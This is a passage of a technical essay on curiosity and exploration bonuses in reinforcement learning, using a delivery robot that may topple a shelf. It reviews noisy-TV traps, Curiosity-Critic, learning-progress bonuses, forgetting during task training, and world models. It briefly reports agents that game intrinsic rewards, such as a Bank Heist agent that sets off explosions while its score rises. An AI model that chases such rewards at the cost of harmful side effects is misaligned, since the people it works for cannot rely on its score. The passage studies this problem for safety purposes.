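Suppose the shelf in layout 2 falls half the time when the robot touches it, and the robot earns a prediction-error bonus with a weight of 1. Once the robot has learned the odds, touching the shelf still brings a discounted bonus of 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.20. That is more than the 0.125 it loses on the delivery, so it makes the detour every time and knocks the shelf over about 500 times in 1,000 deliveries. If the shelf fell at every touch, the error would shrink to zero and the robot would go back to the clear route.

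If the shelf falls with probability q, even a perfect forecast leaves an average error of q × (1 − q). This error is largest, and the detour most attractive, when q is 0.5. With the numbers above, the robot keeps making the detour forever if q is between about 0.19 and 0.81, and eventually stops if q is outside that range.

The shelf can cause this problem even if its fall isn't truly random. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information can have the same effect. If the fall depends on how heavy the boxes on the shelf are, and the robot's camera can't see inside them, the fall will seem random to the robot.

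### Agents caught by noise

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in the games they studied, so they built a test for it in a 3-D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward only for reaching it. Agents with no curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

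This happened both with random features and with features from a one-step inverse model, which are supposed to leave out distractions. The agent controls this television, unlike leaves in the wind. A new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent changed the channel, so encoding the picture helps the inverse model infer the agent's action. A shelf that falls at random when touched is similar, because the agent's action triggers the event but the outcome is random.

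The random network distillation experiments contain an unplanned trap. Burda and colleagues compared their method with a bonus for errors in predicting the features of the next observation, changing only what the predictor network had to predict. They also tested a third agent with no bonus.

| Game | Random network distillation | No bonus | Forecast error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
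| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forecast-error bonus did much worse than the agent with no bonus, and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, which made its exact position hard to predict. Near the edge of a room, the agent could not reliably predict which room it would see after one more step. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

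Random network distillation avoids this trap because the target network always gives the same output for the same image. After enough visits, both rooms are familiar and neither earns much of a bonus. The same would be true of the random shelf, since the robot would soon have seen it both standing and fallen many times. The method works less well when the noise keeps producing new images.

Bonuses based on visit counts can also reward an agent for watching meaningless changes. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* applies the square-root count bonus to an agent that can either inspect an alarm or keep a changing display active. The agent would earn about 18.6 for 100 observations of the same label, but about 34.6 if those observations were spread evenly over four labels, even if the order of the labels were meaningless. Over a long enough period, the agent therefore earns more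 by keeping the display active than by inspecting the alarm.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes a trap in the ordinary Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes to rob banks, and can drop dynamite to destroy police cars. An agent that used inverse features and was rewarded only for curiosity kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose even as it explored less of the maze.

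Of all these experiments, the one on Bank Heist comes closest to showing a harmful side effect. The agent kept setting off explosions at least partly because it could not predict them, and anyone judging it by its score would have thought it was doing well.

### Subtracting the part due to chance

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and subtract it. Their forecasting network has two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts its variance, or how widely each pixel is likely to vary around the forecast. The training loss divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so the network can reduce its loss on random pixels by predicting a high variance for them. The loss also rises with the logarithm of the variance, which discourages the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. The bonus is:

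bonus = average over pixels of (squared error − η × predicted variance)

The constant η sets how much of the variance to subtract. If a single pixel showed whether the shelf had fallen, the network would learn a forecast of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. With η at 1, the bonus would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The team first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained only to reduce squared error kept giving a much larger bonus for the random pairs. With the subtraction, both kinds of pair eventually earned the same bonus. In a small grid of rooms, the team then added an action that filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus explored much less after this change, while one with the subtraction explored about as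 much as before.

In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Random network distillation and inverse features both performed worse with this action available. The photographs were probably too varied for the random network distillation bonus to fade. Without the noise, both methods did better than the subtraction, which used raw pixels in these tests.

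In these two games, the team set η to 2 and let the bonus fall below zero. With that setting, a robot that knew the odds would get −0.25 for touching the random shelf, so it would have a reason to leave the shelf alone. But it would be avoiding the uncertainty rather than the damage, because it would get zero for touching a shelf that always fell.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not separate the two kinds of error cleanly, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. This could keep an agent from learning about side effects. If the network wrongly predicted a high variance for a shelf the robot had never touched, subtracting it would remove the bonus before the robot had learned anything about the shelf.

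### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's answer to the same problem in 1991 was to reward learning progress. In its simplest form, the agent makes a forecast, sees what happens, trains on it, and then measures how much its error on that event has fallen:

bonus = error before training on the event − error after training on it

This reward should approach zero for noise, because training doesn't help the agent predict the next random event. But training does improve the agent's prediction of the event it has just seen. Suppose the robot forecasts a 0.5 probability that the shelf will fall, and each training step moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. If the shelf falls, the forecast rises to 0.55 and the squared error on that fall drops from 0.25 to 0.2025. If the shelf stays up, the forecast drops to 0.45 and the error shrinks by the same amount. Either way, the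 robot earns 0.0475 without learning anything more about the odds. That is too little to justify the detour when the robot has parcels to deliver, but it might be enough when it has none.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a more ambitious goal, which is to reward each training step for reducing the model's error on everything the agent has experienced so far. Calculating this directly would be very slow. But if future rewards count as much as present ones, most of the terms cancel, because the error after one training step is also the error before the next. For each event, this leaves:

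bonus = current error − error that will remain after training

The agent can't know the second term in advance, so another network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each training step. The bonus would be ordinary prediction-error curiosity if the critic always output zero, and the simple form of learning progress if it output the error left after a single training step.

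The critic should settle at 0.25 for the random shelf. If the robot forecast a 0.1 chance of a fall, its error would average 0.41 and its bonus 0.16. The bonus would fall to zero as the forecast approached 0.5. The critic averages over many contacts, so a single outcome affects it less.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid of cells, each with a screen of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern, while every pixel in the right half was random on every visit. The agents started just inside the right half and moved for 35,000 steps, and the team measured how well their models predicted the screens in the left half. The table gives averages over five runs, along with the share of time each agent spent in the left half near the end of a run.

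| Bonus | Final error | Time in predictable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the screen | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| Simple learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Random network distillation, given the location | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

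Four of the bonuses did worse than moving at random, although random movement works unusually well on a grid with no walls. Random network distillation succeeded when it received the agent's location, which soon became familiar, but failed when it received the screen, which never became familiar in the random half.

Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's high error to the time it spent among random cells. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent spent more time in the predictable half than the random walker did and still ended with more than twice the walker's error.

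The error score covers only the predictable half, so an agent would get no credit for learning the correct odds for the random half and would lose nothing by avoiding that half. This scoring is reasonable when the randomness is just static, but it would be poor for the robot, because the shelf would be in the random half.

Bhaskara and Wang also note that the critic subtracts any error the model can't reduce, whether or not it comes from chance. They see this as an efficient use of limited capacity. But if the robot's model left out the shelf, the critic could learn to predict the resulting errors, and the bonus would fade even though the shelf fell in a predictable way. Ordinary prediction-error curiosity would keep sending the robot back to the shelf because the model's predictions there would still be wrong.

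*Beyond Noisy-TVs* takes a similar approach. In this paper, Hou, An and Du (2025) introduce Learning Progress Monitoring, which compares the current model with the version before its last update:

bonus = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

A second network, trained on the previous model's recent errors, supplies the expected value. The current model has not trained on the event, so the robot can't get a bonus just for remembering the latest outcome. Once the robot knows that the shelf falls half the time, both terms equal the logarithm of 0.25 and the bonus is zero. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the bonus is zero only when the model has learned nothing.

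In the test with handwritten digits, the bonus for both random and predictable pairs fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With Mavor-Parker and colleagues' subtraction, this took about 400 steps, and until then the bonus differed between the two kinds of pair. In a 3-D maze with 2,176 possible positions, agents with the new bonus visited an average of 1,348 across three conditions, two of them noisy. This was 7.6 percent more than agents using the next best method, although a different method did best in the condition without noise.

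Hou and colleagues also used a simulated car that must rock back and forth to get up a hill. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
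| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with inverse features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but its lead over ensemble disagreement is small. With noise, its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so five runs are too few to tell which is better.

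### When every forecast is 0.5

Ensemble disagreement should handle noise well, because the bonus doesn't depend on the outcome of any particular event. In the earlier example, five forecasts ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a bonus of 0.10. If the shelf turns out to fall half the time, all five should move towards 0.5 and the bonus should disappear. The average forecast is 0.5 both before and after, at first because the models have too little data about the shelf, and later because it falls in about half of their training examples.

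Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran a small simulation that shows the same pattern. An agent chose between samples from a smooth curve and samples of pure noise. Disagreement within an ensemble fell over time for both, but the variance that their own network predicted fell for the curve and stayed high for the noise.

In practice, the models can take a long time to agree, and the agent may spend that time watching noise. This is a likely reason the ensemble lost a third of its coverage in the car experiment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports a similar problem with information gain, the quantity that disagreement is meant to approximate. In its experiments, Dreamer agents explored environments where walls or obstacles appeared either predictably or at random. Information gain helped them explore the predictable environments but had trouble in the random ones, because in practice it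 often failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A bonus for empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings, worked better there.

### Whether the forecast survives the filter

Disagreement, variance subtraction and the various forms of learning progress can all stop rewarding the robot for touching a random shelf while keeping the shelf in its model. They change the bonus, but the model still has to predict what happens next, so it can keep predicting a fall with probability 0.5. A designer could multiply that probability by a penalty for a fall and use the result to choose a route.

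The forecast is harder to use if the model predicts images. Bhaskara and Wang note that a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome. The average of a standing shelf and a fallen one is a blurred picture with a faint shelf in each position, and a program that checks predicted images for fallen shelves might not recognise the fallen one. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' network predicts variance, which would help because it would show that contact makes those pixels uncertain. The network did predict high variance across most of the image for random digit pairs, though no agent caused those changes. Their policy doesn't share a network with the forecasting model, so the robot would need some other way to use the forecast.

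A method that filters the features may remove the shelf altogether. In the earlier example, the robot nudges the shelf half the time and waits the other half. If every nudge topples the shelf, including the shelf in the features lowers a one-step inverse model's loss by one bit per example. If only half the nudges topple it, a standing shelf could mean either action, and the reduction falls to 0.31 bits. If one nudge in 100 does, it falls to about 0.005 bits. So the less often an action causes harm, the less it helps the inverse model to include that harm in the features.

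Hidden-state curiosity has a similar problem. It rewards an agent for how far a new observation shifts the agent's beliefs about its hidden state, which is its compact internal summary of the situation. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) tested this bonus on agents in mazes and found that it made them more resistant to noise than prediction-error curiosity did.

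But suppose the hidden state records whether the shelf is standing. Before contact, the robot puts the chance of a fall at 50%, and afterwards it knows whether the shelf fell. Its beliefs shift by one bit every time, so the bonus never fades. The bonus would fade if the hidden state left out the shelf, but then the robot could no longer predict the fall. The study's mazes don't show which of these would happen with a side effect.

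Random network distillation doesn't lose the forecast, because it never had one.

None of these studies tests whether an agent learns the correct odds of a random side effect that it causes. In the tests researchers designed, the noise is a meaningless pattern, an unrelated photograph or static, and an agent does best by ignoring it. Hou and colleagues ran one test on a grid with pools of lava, where too much curiosity can kill the agent. Their method and prediction-error curiosity with inverse features did about equally well there, and better than the other bonuses. But falling into the lava stops the agent from reaching its goal, so the task reward already gives it a reason to stay out.

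### A shelf that falls once in 100 times

Suppose contact topples the shelf only once in 100 times. The chance of touching it 50 times without seeing it fall is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, so the robot will probably learn that the shelf is safe. A network trained on 50 contacts without a fall to minimise squared error would predict a probability of falling close to zero. Five such networks would make nearly the same prediction, and the disagreement bonus would disappear before the robot had seen any harm.

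An ideal learner would be more careful. If it began by treating every probability of a fall as equally likely, then after 50 contacts without a fall it would estimate the probability at 1 in 52. That is close to the true value, and if a fall did as much harm as losing 1,000 deliveries, it would be reason enough to stay away. But a bonus based on variance would give even this learner little reason to investigate further, because the variance of its beliefs would have dropped from 0.083 to less than 0.0004, and the bonus ignores how much harm an unlikely event can do.

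The robot would have to touch the shelf 299 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall at least once. It would need about 400 touches to estimate the probability of a fall with a standard error of half the true value. Those 400 touches would knock the shelf over about four times, which is acceptable only where people can undo the damage.

In layout 1, the robot would collect this evidence even without a bonus, since 10,000 deliveries would include about 100 falls. In layout 2, its only evidence comes from the contacts that its bonus leads it to make.

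Small details of the bonus also matter more when the event is rare. Bhaskara and Wang replace any negative bonus with zero. Suppose the robot correctly predicts a 0.01 chance of a fall, and the critic correctly estimates the average squared error at about 0.01. When the shelf stays up, the error is below the critic's estimate, so the bonus would be negative and is set to zero. When the shelf falls, the bonus is about 0.97. The average bonus is therefore almost the same as it would be without subtracting the critic's estimate. With Learning Progress Monitoring, which uses logarithms and keeps negative values, the bonus would be about −9.1 for the same fall and about 0.09 for each contact without a fall.

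The second bonus averages zero over many contacts, but a robot that learned quickly from its latest rewards might avoid the shelf for a while after a fall. With the first bonus, the same fall would encourage it to go back. Neither response depends on whether the fall did any damage. The noise tests don't reveal these effects, because their noise appears every time the agent triggers it.

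## Whether knowledge gained by exploring survives training on the task

Suppose exploration has worked as hoped. The robot in layout 2 has toppled the shelf a few times, and its model predicts that another touch would topple it again. The robot then spends months delivering parcels by the clear route while its networks keep training. A designer can use the prediction after those months only if the model still makes it.

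### How a forecast can disappear

Most exploration bonuses fade as the agent learns. In the earlier example with a visit-count bonus, the robot stopped going to the shelf after ten falls, so it collected no new evidence about the shelf. The model can then lose what it learned about the shelf, because a neural network uses the same weights for many situations, and training on one can change its predictions about another.

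A model with only two adjustable numbers, b and w, is enough to show this. At each step it forecasts the probability of a fall as:

forecast = b + w × contact

Here contact is 1 if the robot is touching the shelf and 0 if it isn't, and both b and w start at 0. Suppose the model first trains only on contacts, each followed by a fall. Gradient descent, the standard training method, raises b and w equally until each is 0.5 and the forecast is 1. The model then trains only on the clear route, where contact is always 0 and nothing falls, so training lowers b to 0 and leaves w at 0.5. The forecast for touching the shelf has dropped from 1 to 0.5, although the robot has no new evidence that the shelf is steadier. A real robot would also record ordinary steps while exploring, and a real network has far more weights, but any weight used in two situations can change in this way.

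Training on a mixture of old contacts and new deliveries would avoid the problem, because b = 0 and w = 1 fits both. Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer holds only the latest 20,000 steps, the last contact drops out after 5,000 trips on the clear route. If it holds everything, after 10,000 such trips it contains ten contacts among 40,060 steps, and about one in 80 random batches of 50 steps includes a contact. That may be enough to preserve a simple forecast, but a model without enough capacity to fit everything could get all ten contacts wrong and hardly increase its average error.

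### Skills lost on the way to Room 7

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied how training on a new task affects an agent's existing skills. They divided the task's states into those near the start and those the agent can reach only later. An agent that starts with good skills for the later states has to practise the early ones first, and it may lose those skills before it reaches the states where it needs them.

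Researchers first trained an agent on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that began at Room 7, then trained it on the whole game from the first room, using random network distillation as an exploration bonus. While the agent learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to rise after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but it did not fully recover. The exploration bonus did not prevent the loss, perhaps because the agent had to solve the earlier rooms before it could reach Room 7, however novel that room was.

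The same thing happened to a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall. The arm could already do the last two tasks but forgot them while it learned the first two. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the wall task had dropped to zero, but its network still held part of what it knew and gave a high probability to some of the right actions. After 500,000 steps, that knowledge was gone too. When the agent later relearned the task, it found a different solution.

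Wołczyk and colleagues studied the dungeon game NetHack, starting from an agent trained to imitate a rule-based program. In one branch of the dungeon, the player solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. Solving them brings no immediate reward but gives access to equipment that is very useful later. With ordinary training, the agent pursued quicker rewards and lost the ability to solve the puzzles. This is the study's nearest equivalent to the shelf, because the reward gave the agent little reason to keep the skill at the time, although solving the puzzles, unlike the shelf, eventually helps the agent earn reward.

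### Four ways to keep a skill

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four standard remedies for forgetting. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the robot in layout 2, which no longer goes near the shelf.

| Remedy | How it works | Does it rehearse the shelf? |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that mattered most to the old network | No, it only protects weights |
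| Behavioural cloning | Trains the new policy to act as the old one did in a stored set of old states | Yes, if the stored states include the shelf |
| Kickstarting | Trains the new policy to act as the old one would in the states it visits now | No |
| Episodic memory | Keeps old experience in the replay buffer | Yes, if the old experience includes the shelf |

Behavioural cloning worked best in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot arm, where the agent completed all four jobs in 80 percent of attempts. Ordinary training on the arm was hardly better than starting from scratch. Kickstarting failed on both tasks because it also made the agent copy the old policy in early states that the old policy had never trained on. Kickstarting did best in NetHack, where it helped raise the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000, but it had trouble preserving the agent's skill at the box puzzles, which the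 agent didn't encounter early in training. Behavioural cloning rehearsed the puzzles from stored examples.

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old data during the new training, but it can interfere with learning. In the two-number model, it would keep b between 0 and 0.5. The forecast for the shelf would lose less accuracy, but the robot would also expect some falls on the clear route, where there are none.

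These results concern skills, and forecasts might be more or less durable. The agents had no world model, and the researchers tested only the agents' behavior. Wołczyk and colleagues also cared only about performance on the new task, so they had no reason to preserve anything the task didn't need. In all three of their environments, the agent eventually needs the lost skill again, so forgetting it lowers the score. But if the robot forgets the shelf, it makes just as many deliveries, and nobody monitoring its task reward would notice.

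### What benchmarks for reward-free training carry over

Some benchmarks directly test whether exploring without a task reward helps an agent learn a task later. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) had agents explore for up to 2 million steps with one of eight bonuses, including the intrinsic curiosity module, random network distillation and ensemble disagreement. Each agent then had 100,000 steps to learn one of twelve tasks, such as walking, jumping or reaching for a target, with a two-legged body, a four-legged body or a robot arm.

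The best methods reached 40 to 70 percent of the score of an agent trained on the task for 2 million steps. When agents received exact positions and speeds instead of images, starting from random weights was about as good as most of the bonuses. A longer exploration phase didn't reliably help either, since scores stayed level or fell in nine of 18 comparisons.

The procedure also discards most of what would be useful for modeling side effects. When the task begins, the agent keeps its policy, value network and encoder, but starts with an empty replay buffer. It does not keep the networks that predict the next observation, which the intrinsic curiosity module and ensemble disagreement use to calculate their bonuses. A robot trained this way would lose its ability to predict the falling shelf before its first delivery, even though no training on the task had overwritten it.

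In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) used the image-based version of the benchmark to test agents that learn a world model and keep it for the task. The table shows scores for agents with and without a world model, as percentages of an expert's score. Both exploring agents used disagreement bonuses, and the one with a world model was Plan2Explore.

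| | No exploration first | Exploration first |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 17.7% | 39.0% |
| World model | 28.2% | 76.6% |

Exploring added about 21 points without a world model and 48 points with one. Rajeswar and colleagues also tested which parts of the agent to keep when training on the task. Keeping the world model helped most. Keeping the value network always hurt performance, since it had learned to predict bonuses rather than task rewards. Keeping the policy helped with walking and running but hurt performance with the arm, which had to find a particular target. They reached 93.6 percent by choosing which parts to keep and using a different bonus and a new planner.

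This is good evidence that something in the world model survives the switch from exploring to training on the task, at least for 100,000 steps. The exploration bonus may not be responsible, because world models built from random actions were among the most useful for the robot arm. Like the earlier cheetah experiment, the benchmark measures only how well the agent does its task, so a world model could lose information about loose objects without lowering the score.

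### A world model that stays fixed and one that keeps learning

The simplest way to preserve a prediction is to stop training the model that makes it. If the designer freezes the robot's world model after exploration and trains only the policy, the model will make the same prediction about the shelf after 10,000 deliveries as it did before the first. Sekar and colleagues used a model learned through exploration in this way, training new policies inside it without collecting new data.

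But a frozen model can't correct its mistakes or learn anything that exploration missed. Rajeswar and colleagues tried planning with the world model without updating it after exploration. This beat an agent that had spent 100,000 steps learning the task with no exploration first, but high scores required updating the model on the task. The more the model's predictions shifted during task training, the worse the original model performed compared with the updated one, with a correlation of −0.62. An engineer who wants more deliveries therefore has a reason to keep training the model, which could degrade its shelf forecast.

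A large replay buffer offers a compromise. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) used one to train a world model across a series of tasks, and the resulting agent outperformed the best earlier methods that didn't need to be told which task they were on. But a good score doesn't show which part of the agent retained which knowledge.

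Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, examined the parts separately, using DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, on small grid worlds with doors, lava and several rooms. In a first test with two tasks and no old data, scores on the first task fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 after training on the second. Nijjer then trained agents on four tasks in a row with a buffer that kept everything. The agents retained three of the tasks, but scores on the fourth dropped to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs.

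The world model had not forgotten that task. It still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded steps as well as it had at first, and still predicted when an episode would end. Nijjer froze the model and retrained only the policy, with no new experience. The policy recovered the lost skill in all three runs when it imitated its own most successful imagined attempts, but in none when it was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning inside the same frozen model.

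For the robot, this suggests that a policy could lose its learned behavior around the shelf while the world model could still predict the fall. It also suggests that the buffer matters more than keeping the model in a separate network. The evidence is thin, because the study is a single-author preprint with three runs per experiment and no exploration bonus. Nijjer also tested whether the model retained information about rewards, values and episode endings, all of which mattered to one of the tasks. The shelf matters to none of them, so the finding that the world model retains what it learned might not extend to the shelf.

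A designer could also keep two world models, a frozen one to forecast side effects and another that keeps learning the task. The frozen model's encoder would have to be frozen too. When Nijjer froze only the policy and let the world model train without old data, the policy's scores fell almost to zero, because the world model's internal states no longer meant what they had when the policy was trained. A program trained to recognise "shelf on the floor" in those states could fail for the same reason. Even a completely frozen model would go out of date if someone bolted the shelf to the wall or put a less stable one beside it.

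### Following a forecast through training

None of these studies measures whether an agent keeps a forecast that its task doesn't need. A researcher could find out by extending the test proposed earlier, in which two robots learn to deliver parcels in layout 2 and only one earns a bonus. Both world models would start from the same random weights and learn to predict images. After the first 10,000 steps, the researcher would switch off the bonus and let both robots deliver parcels for another 100,000. Both models would get the same number of steps and training updates throughout.

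To test the forecasts, the researcher would drive another robot into the shelf 200 times and past it 200 times, and keep these recordings out of the training data. At regular intervals, from before the first training step to the end of the last delivery, the researcher would give each model the images leading up to each contact or near miss and the robot's next few actions. The model would forecast the probability that the shelf would be on the floor three steps later, and its score would be the squared error. If the shelf falls, a forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 0.05 scores about 0.90. The near misses would reveal whether a model predicts that the shelf will fall whatever the robot does.

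The errors on contacts could follow several patterns. The numbers here are only examples.

| Bonus robot after exploring | Bonus robot after task training | Other robot after task training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | Exploring taught the forecast, and it survived |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Exploring taught the forecast, and task training erased it |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Exploring never taught the forecast |
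| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | The robot didn't need the bonus to learn it |

Even if both robots take the same number of steps, they may not touch the shelf equally often, since only the robot with the bonus has a reason to touch it. The researcher should therefore train a third model, for a robot that never earns a bonus, on recordings from the robot that does. If this model forecasts the fall as well as the model of the robot with the bonus, the bonus helped only by supplying data, and a designer could get the same benefit by adding a few recorded collisions to the training set.

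The test would also be worth repeating with a buffer that discards old data and with a frozen model. Because a model's internal states can drift, the researcher would have to read the forecasts from predicted images or train a new detector at every checkpoint. Otherwise a forecast might seem to have vanished when only its encoding had changed. Three runs would probably be too few, since Nijjer found that even runs with the same random seed could turn out very differently.

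### Bonuses for varied answers

An agent built on a large language model has probably already learned from text that shelves can fall when something hits them, so it has less to learn about ordinary physical facts by exploring. It could still learn things that no text contains, such as whether a particular shelf is bolted to the wall.

But the exploration bonuses that researchers have adapted for language models don't necessarily reward finding out such things. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, gave a model a bonus for producing varied answers to the same prompt, mainly in mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem. A program averages the model's internal activations over each answer, which gives a list of numbers, h, that summarises it. The bonus is large when h differs from the summaries of the other answers:

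bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over all the answers in the group

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose three of four answers have the summary (1, 0), the fourth has (0, 1), and λ is 1. Σ then has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of the three similar answers gets a bonus of 1/4, and the unusual one gets 1/2. The program adds a multiple of this bonus to the reward for a correct answer.

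The bonus depends only on the prompt and the answers. If a delivery agent wrote four plans and only one involved pushing the shelf, that plan could earn a larger bonus for being different, regardless of whether the agent carried it out or the shelf fell. Each answer is compared only with others in the same group, so the bonus doesn't shrink as the agent sees an outcome repeatedly, unlike a bonus based on visit counts.

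Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts. With many attempts, however, the trained model could do worse than the original, which suggests that training had made some correct but unusual solutions harder to find. The bonus prevented this. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as one trained without it did in 256. A bonus that stays active during task training can therefore protect some of what a model could do beforehand. Here it protected the variety of the model's solutions, but nobody tested the model's predictions about the world.

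### Learning from the next state

Training a language model to predict the results of its actions comes closer to what the hopeful view requires. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with recordings of experts performing tasks such as shopping online or moving objects around a simulated house. At each point in a recording, they had the model suggest other actions, carried them out and saved the results as text. The model then learned to predict each result from the situation and the action, and finally to imitate the experts. Zhang and colleagues say the prediction stage encourages the model to capture regularities, including side effects.

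This method has no exploration bonus. The unusual actions come from the model's own suggestions, and the training loss makes the model predict their consequences even if no reward depends on them. Unlike in random network distillation, the same network makes the predictions and chooses the actions, so the policy has direct access to what the model learns. The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model.

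| Tasks | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% |
| Customer service with software tools (Tau-Bench) | 35.9% | 40.8% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% |

On household tasks unlike those in training, the success rate rose from 63.3 to 78.1 percent. Performance also improved steadily as the model tried more alternative actions at each point. Zhang and colleagues also tested using the same alternative actions only to teach the model to prefer the expert's choice, without showing it the results. This helped less and training soon became unstable, so the model seems to have benefited more from seeing the consequences of actions than from knowing which one the expert preferred.

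The benefit also survived later training. On three sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues followed imitation with reinforcement learning on the task reward. Models that had first learned to predict results still did better than those that had only imitated, although the gap sometimes narrowed. This is some evidence that knowledge of consequences lasts, but the lead is in task success, and the later stages don't train the model to predict results. A shopping agent might keep what it learned about search pages, which helps it buy the right shirt, but lose what it learned about actions that cause trouble for other people.

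A model trained to predict only the next state also misses delayed effects. In the earlier example of the slow shelf, the model would learn from its training data that a nudge does nothing. It also can't learn about anything the environment doesn't report. Zhang and colleagues mention online forms that appear to go through without showing whether every entry was correct. The model would likewise miss a side effect on someone who never appears on the page.

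### How far the game results carry over

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several exploration bonuses, using the same learning algorithm and amount of training for each. The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but success there did not predict success in other Atari games that are hard to explore. On five of six hard games, the bonuses did about as well as a simple method that sometimes picks a random action. On easier games they usually lowered the score. Findings about forgetting in Montezuma's Revenge may not generalize either, although Wołczyk and colleagues found similar losses in NetHack and on the robot arm.

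Any network, from the two-number model to a language model, can lose a forecast if training changes the weights that produce it and no longer includes the relevant examples. How much a language model would lose is harder to predict, because Wołczyk and colleagues did not study models with more than a billion parameters, and today's language-model agents are usually much larger.

Language models also learn about ordinary physical events from a huge number of examples, while a robot might learn about its shelf from ten. It seems likely that this makes general knowledge more durable, so a language-model agent will probably still know that shelves can fall after long training on deliveries. It is more likely to forget local facts it learned by exploring, such as that this shelf is loose or that a particular command deletes a colleague's files. An exploration bonus would be most useful for discovering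 these local facts, and the agent could record them in a file that it checks before acting instead of relying on its weights.

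## What turns a foreseen side effect into an avoided one

Suppose that after months of deliveries, the robot's model still predicts that touching the shelf will topple it. In layout 1, where going around the shelf reduces the robot's reward by 0.125, this prediction doesn't change the robot's behavior until someone penalizes toppling the shelf.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let p be the probability that the model gives to a fall, and let λ be the penalty the designer charges for one, measured in deliveries. Contact comes at step 2, so discounting multiplies the expected penalty by 0.81. A robot that plans with its model takes the long route only if:

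0.81 × λ × p > 0.125

Dividing by 0.81 gives λ × p > 0.154, so a less confident forecast needs a larger penalty.

| Forecast probability of a fall | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 |
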